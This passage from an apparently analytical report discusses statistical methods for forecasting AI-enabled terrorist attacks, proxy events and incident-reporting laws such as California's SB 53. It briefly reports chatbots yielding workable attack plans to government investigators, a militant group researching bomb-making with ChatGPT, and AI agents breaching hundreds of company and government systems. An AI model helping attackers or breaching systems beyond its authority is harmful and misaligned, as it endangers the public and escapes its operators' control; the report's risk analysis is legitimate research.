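Even 27,000 attacks would provide little evidence about the far tail. With α = 2.4, the expected number killing 10,000 or more people is below two, so a taper starting at that size would still go unnoticed.

### Data for clustering

A dispersion index calculated from ten yearly counts varies a great deal by chance alone. For a Poisson process with a constant rate, nine times the index approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom. The index therefore exceeds 1.88 in 5% of cases, so an observed value below about 1.9 is not good evidence of clustering.

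The next table shows how often this test would detect self-excitation. It assumes many events in each period, a constant background rate and triggering that ends well within the period.

| Branching ratio n | True dispersion index | Chance of detection with ten counts | Counts needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 13% | about 270 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 90% | 8 |

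The research on mass killings suggested ratios between 0.1 and 0.3, if contagion exists at all, so ten years of counts could easily fail to show it. Monthly counts would give 270 periods in less than 23 years, but they would split up any cluster that lasts longer than a month.

The test can also indicate clustering when no event triggers another. If the expected count rises steadily from 10 to 30 over ten years, the index will be about 3.3 even though the events are independent. The use of AI is growing quickly, so a forecaster has to allow for exposure before treating a high index as a sign of anything else.

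To separate imitation from a shared cause, researchers need to record when each event happened, when the public learned of it, what method the attackers used, and whether they knew of earlier attacks.

### Smaller and earlier events as substitutes

Serious plots are common enough to count, but a forecaster also needs to know the chance that a plot ends in a catastrophe.

Suppose there are 20 serious plots a year, the police eventually learn of all of them, and none of the 100 plots in five years ends in a catastrophe. The 95% upper limit on the chance of catastrophe per plot is then about 3 in 100. Multiplying by 20 plots a year gives an upper limit of 0.6 catastrophes a year. Someone who knew nothing about the plots would get the same limit, 3/5, from five years without a catastrophe, because the number of plots cancels out.

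Earlier events are therefore much better evidence of a change in the rate of catastrophes than of its level. If the number of plots jumps from 20 to 40 in one year, the increase is about 4.5 times the standard deviation of a Poisson count with mean 20, so it is very unlikely to be chance. If the chance that a plot leads to catastrophe has not changed, the rate of catastrophes has doubled too. Inferences from other kinds of earlier events depend on similar assumptions.

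| Event | Assumption linking it to catastrophes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted plots | The police stop a steady share of plots, and these resemble the rest | Skilled attackers are harder to catch, and the police may start looking harder |
| Banned accounts | Companies catch a steady share of dangerous users | Better detection raises the count, and a move to downloadable models lowers it |
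| Hoaxes | Hoaxers react to the same news as real attackers | Most hoaxers have no wish to kill anyone |
| Seized materials | Attackers need these materials, and the police find a steady share | Attackers may change weapons, or the police may change their priorities |
| Near misses | Only luck or a small mistake prevented a catastrophe | AI may correct the mistakes |

Near misses are the events most similar to catastrophes, but their number can fall as the risk of catastrophe rises. Suppose there are ten serious attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. That gives an average of 9.9 near misses and 0.1 catastrophes a year. If AI raises the chance to 5%, near misses fall to 9.5 while catastrophes become five times as frequent. A forecaster should therefore record why each attempt failed and whether current AI models could have helped the attacker avoid that failure.

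Hoaxes are the weakest substitute for the overall rate, but they may help researchers study imitation. They take little effort or time, so they should increase sooner after publicity than attacks do. A wave of hoaxes after an attack shows that the news reached people who wanted to react to it, but not that any of them would kill.

Several known cases show how loosely such events are connected to catastrophes. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* describes a teenager arrested in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack, who, according to the police, may have used AI in the planning. Breaking Defense (2026) lists smaller attacks linked to chatbots, including one in Las Vegas in January 2025 and a school shooting in Canada in February 2026. These cases belong in a count of AI use by attackers, but they provide almost no evidence about the chance of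 a million deaths, because conventional weapons limit the harm whatever help the attacker receives.

Tests of AI models measure the opportunity for misuse, not attempts at it. Juelich describes an investigation, published in November 2026 by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, in which investigators obtained workable attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This result cannot be turned into an attack rate, because the investigators were not attackers and a plan is only one step. But if the agency repeated the same test on every major release, it would produce a dated record of when one kind of help became available, which researchers need when looking for a shared cause.

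Tracking several kinds of event is better than tracking one. A company that improves its detection will ban more accounts, but that should not make the police seize more materials. If bans and seizures both rise after the same release, a change in the company's detection is a less likely explanation.

### Tests around releases and publicised attacks

The simplest test of a shared cause is to compare the number of attempts before and after a model release. Suppose there is normally one attempt a month, and a release doubles the rate for six months. We would then expect about six attempts in the six months before a release and 12 in the six months after. Data from about four such releases would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

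In practice, releases come so often that these periods overlap. The forecaster can limit the test to releases that pass a fixed capability threshold, such as one based on the laboratory trial Righetti proposes. The forecaster can also track attempts that the new model does not make easier. If those increase just as much, the cause is probably something other than the release.

Imitation is much harder to detect this way. If each publicised attack leads to 0.3 more attempts within two months, and there are normally two attempts in that time, the forecaster has to distinguish an average of 2.3 attempts from an average of 2. That would take around 370 publicised attacks and as many comparison periods. But if the publicised attacks use distinctive methods, each of which would normally appear only 0.05 times in two months, and all the imitators copy the method, the forecaster has to distinguish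 0.35 from 0.05. About 35 publicised attacks are then enough. Recording methods can therefore reduce the number of cases needed by a factor of more than ten.

How to interpret either result depends on exposure. If users and attempts both double, the average user is no more dangerous than before, although the public is in more danger. A forecaster can measure exposure by the number of users or downloads, or by the amount of use, but should choose the main measure before seeing the results.

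The forecaster also needs to choose the list of releases, the length of the periods, the kinds of attempt and the statistical test in advance. A forecaster who tries 20 unrelated combinations has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result when nothing has changed. Publishing the plan in advance prevents this, as well as later arguments about whether an inconvenient attack should count.

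The plan must also allow for slow discovery. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reported that an Al-Qaeda-aligned group had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi. The article relies on findings from the organization Tech Against Terrorism and appeared more than seven months after the attack. In Boko Haram's case, the delay was years. A test that closes six months after a release will miss many attempts that AI helped with, especially those from the later months, so the forecaster should set a date for a second count.

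### Scoring rival forecasts

A model with enough parameters can fit almost any past record, so a fairer comparison, called out-of-sample scoring, uses events that happened after the forecast. Porter and White used it for the Indonesian attacks, adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that each model gave to the actual outcomes. The difference between two models' totals is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the whole sequence. With natural logarithms, a difference of 2.3 means that one model gave the sequence ten times the probability that the other did.

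The choice of a logarithmic score matters for rare events. Suppose one model gives a catastrophe a 1.05% chance in a certain year, another gives 0.15%, and the catastrophe happens. The Brier score, a common alternative that squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, is nearly the same for both models, at 0.979 and 0.997. Their logarithmic scores differ by 1.95, the natural logarithm of the factor of seven between the forecasts. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a model that assigned zero probability to something that happens. A tail model that allows no attack above 3,300 deaths, like Reich and Porter's fit with the highest threshold, would therefore lose the comparison permanently if an attack killed 3,301 people.

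Clauset and Woodard's forecast for 2012–2021 covered a single yes-or-no outcome, whether an attack as large as September 11 would occur, so the result does little to separate the tail models. The absence of such an attack favors the log-normal over the power law by a factor of about 1.5 in their middle scenario of 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and by about 2.5 with 5,000. Forecasts of yearly attack counts would be more informative. If the true dispersion index is 2 and the counts are fairly large, a model with that index gains about 0.15 in natural-log likelihood a year over a Poisson model with the same average. A tenfold likelihood ratio would then take about 15 years to accumulate, or about three years if the index is 4.

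A model that forecasts ordinary attacks well may still forecast large ones badly, so the forecasts should cover several severity thresholds. With α = 2.4 and 400 attacks a year that kill ten or more people, the expected number is about 16 a year that kill at least 100, and about six a decade that kill at least 1,000. Two tail models may give similar forecasts at the ten-death threshold but different ones at 1,000, and a decade is long enough to detect a large difference at the higher threshold.

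The comparison should include simple models, such as a constant rate and last year's rate. If a self-exciting model predicts no better than last year's rate, its forecasts are evidence only that attacks persist. Instead of keeping only the best model, a forecaster can average all the models' forecasts, weighting each model by the probability it gave to the outcomes so far. Clauset and Woodard chose not to average their tail models, arguing that the usual methods can hide uncertainty about the tail's shape and give intervals that are too narrow. A sensible compromise is to publish the average alongside each model's forecast.

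### Predictions about the first major attack

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may happen. Juelich co-wrote it with, among others, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, who explained the project in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The team counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

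Predictions about a *first* attack can test ideas about methods, but they hardly test models of timing. If only catastrophes trigger other catastrophes, a self-exciting process behaves exactly like a Poisson process with the same background rate until the first catastrophe occurs.

One of the two things Casper thinks people can predict is that the attack will be biological, chemical or cyber. The type of attack matters for severity, since a contagious pathogen has a very different tail from a bomb, but it does not help to choose between independent attacks, imitation and a shared cause. The prediction also depends on the definition of "AI-enabled". If any use of AI is enough, an armed group may already have passed the threshold with guns and explosives.

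He also expects that the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, or a closed model with poor safeguards. Only an attack using a closed model with good safeguards would count against this prediction, and after an attack few people would call the model's safeguards good. To test the prediction properly, someone would have to rate each model's safeguards before the attack.

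This second expectation could help separate the event models if researchers also counted later attempts. If the attackers used a closed model, researchers could see whether attempts fell when the developer repaired its safeguards, which would suggest a shared cause, or faded with public attention, which would suggest imitation. With an open-weight model there is no such repair date, so the two causes would be harder to tell apart.

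Predictions about a second attack would separate the models better. One possible prediction is that another attack on the same scale follows within a year, which is far more likely under self-excitation than under a Poisson process. Another is that unconnected people attempt similar attacks before the first becomes public, which could result from a shared cause but not from imitation of the first attack.

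### What reporting rules and companies provide

Most of these tests need mandatory incident reports. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with incident-reporting rules for the most capable AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

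SB 53's definitions are narrow for statistical purposes. Casper says his team borrowed its thresholds partly from laws of this kind. Harm on that scale will be so rare that a forecaster could learn little more from reports of it than from the news. SB 53 also covers some smaller incidents, but as passed it covers a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. According to Pazzanese, hundreds of company and government systems suffered breaches in 2026 by AI agents that Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had developed. These breaches were not deliberate misuse, but they were numerous enough to count. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack.

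California's rules may soon change. Chen (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, that OpenAI itself had asked the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards. In November the state announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad, so a broader definition of an incident in California could improve the data from other places.

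How the reports are published matters as much as the definition. SB 53 exempts individual reports from the state's public-records law and, starting in 2027, provides for a yearly summary of anonymized, combined figures. Ten summaries would give ten yearly counts, enough to detect only strong clustering. They would not give the dates needed to measure delays between events or compare attempts before and after a release. The state could let approved researchers see dated records without publishing them.

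Companies' voluntary disclosures are more detailed, but their coverage is inconsistent. Anthropic's misuse reports, for example, select cases partly for their novelty. A company could make its figures far more useful by publishing them on a fixed schedule, grouping accounts that belong to one team, and dating both the activity and the ban. It would also need to report when its detection methods changed and how many people used each model, so that a forecaster could distinguish a rise in misuse from better detection or wider use.

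Abraham and colleagues could calculate a rate per mile for self-driving cars because California requires mileage reports, but SB 53 does not require equivalent reports of how much people use a model.
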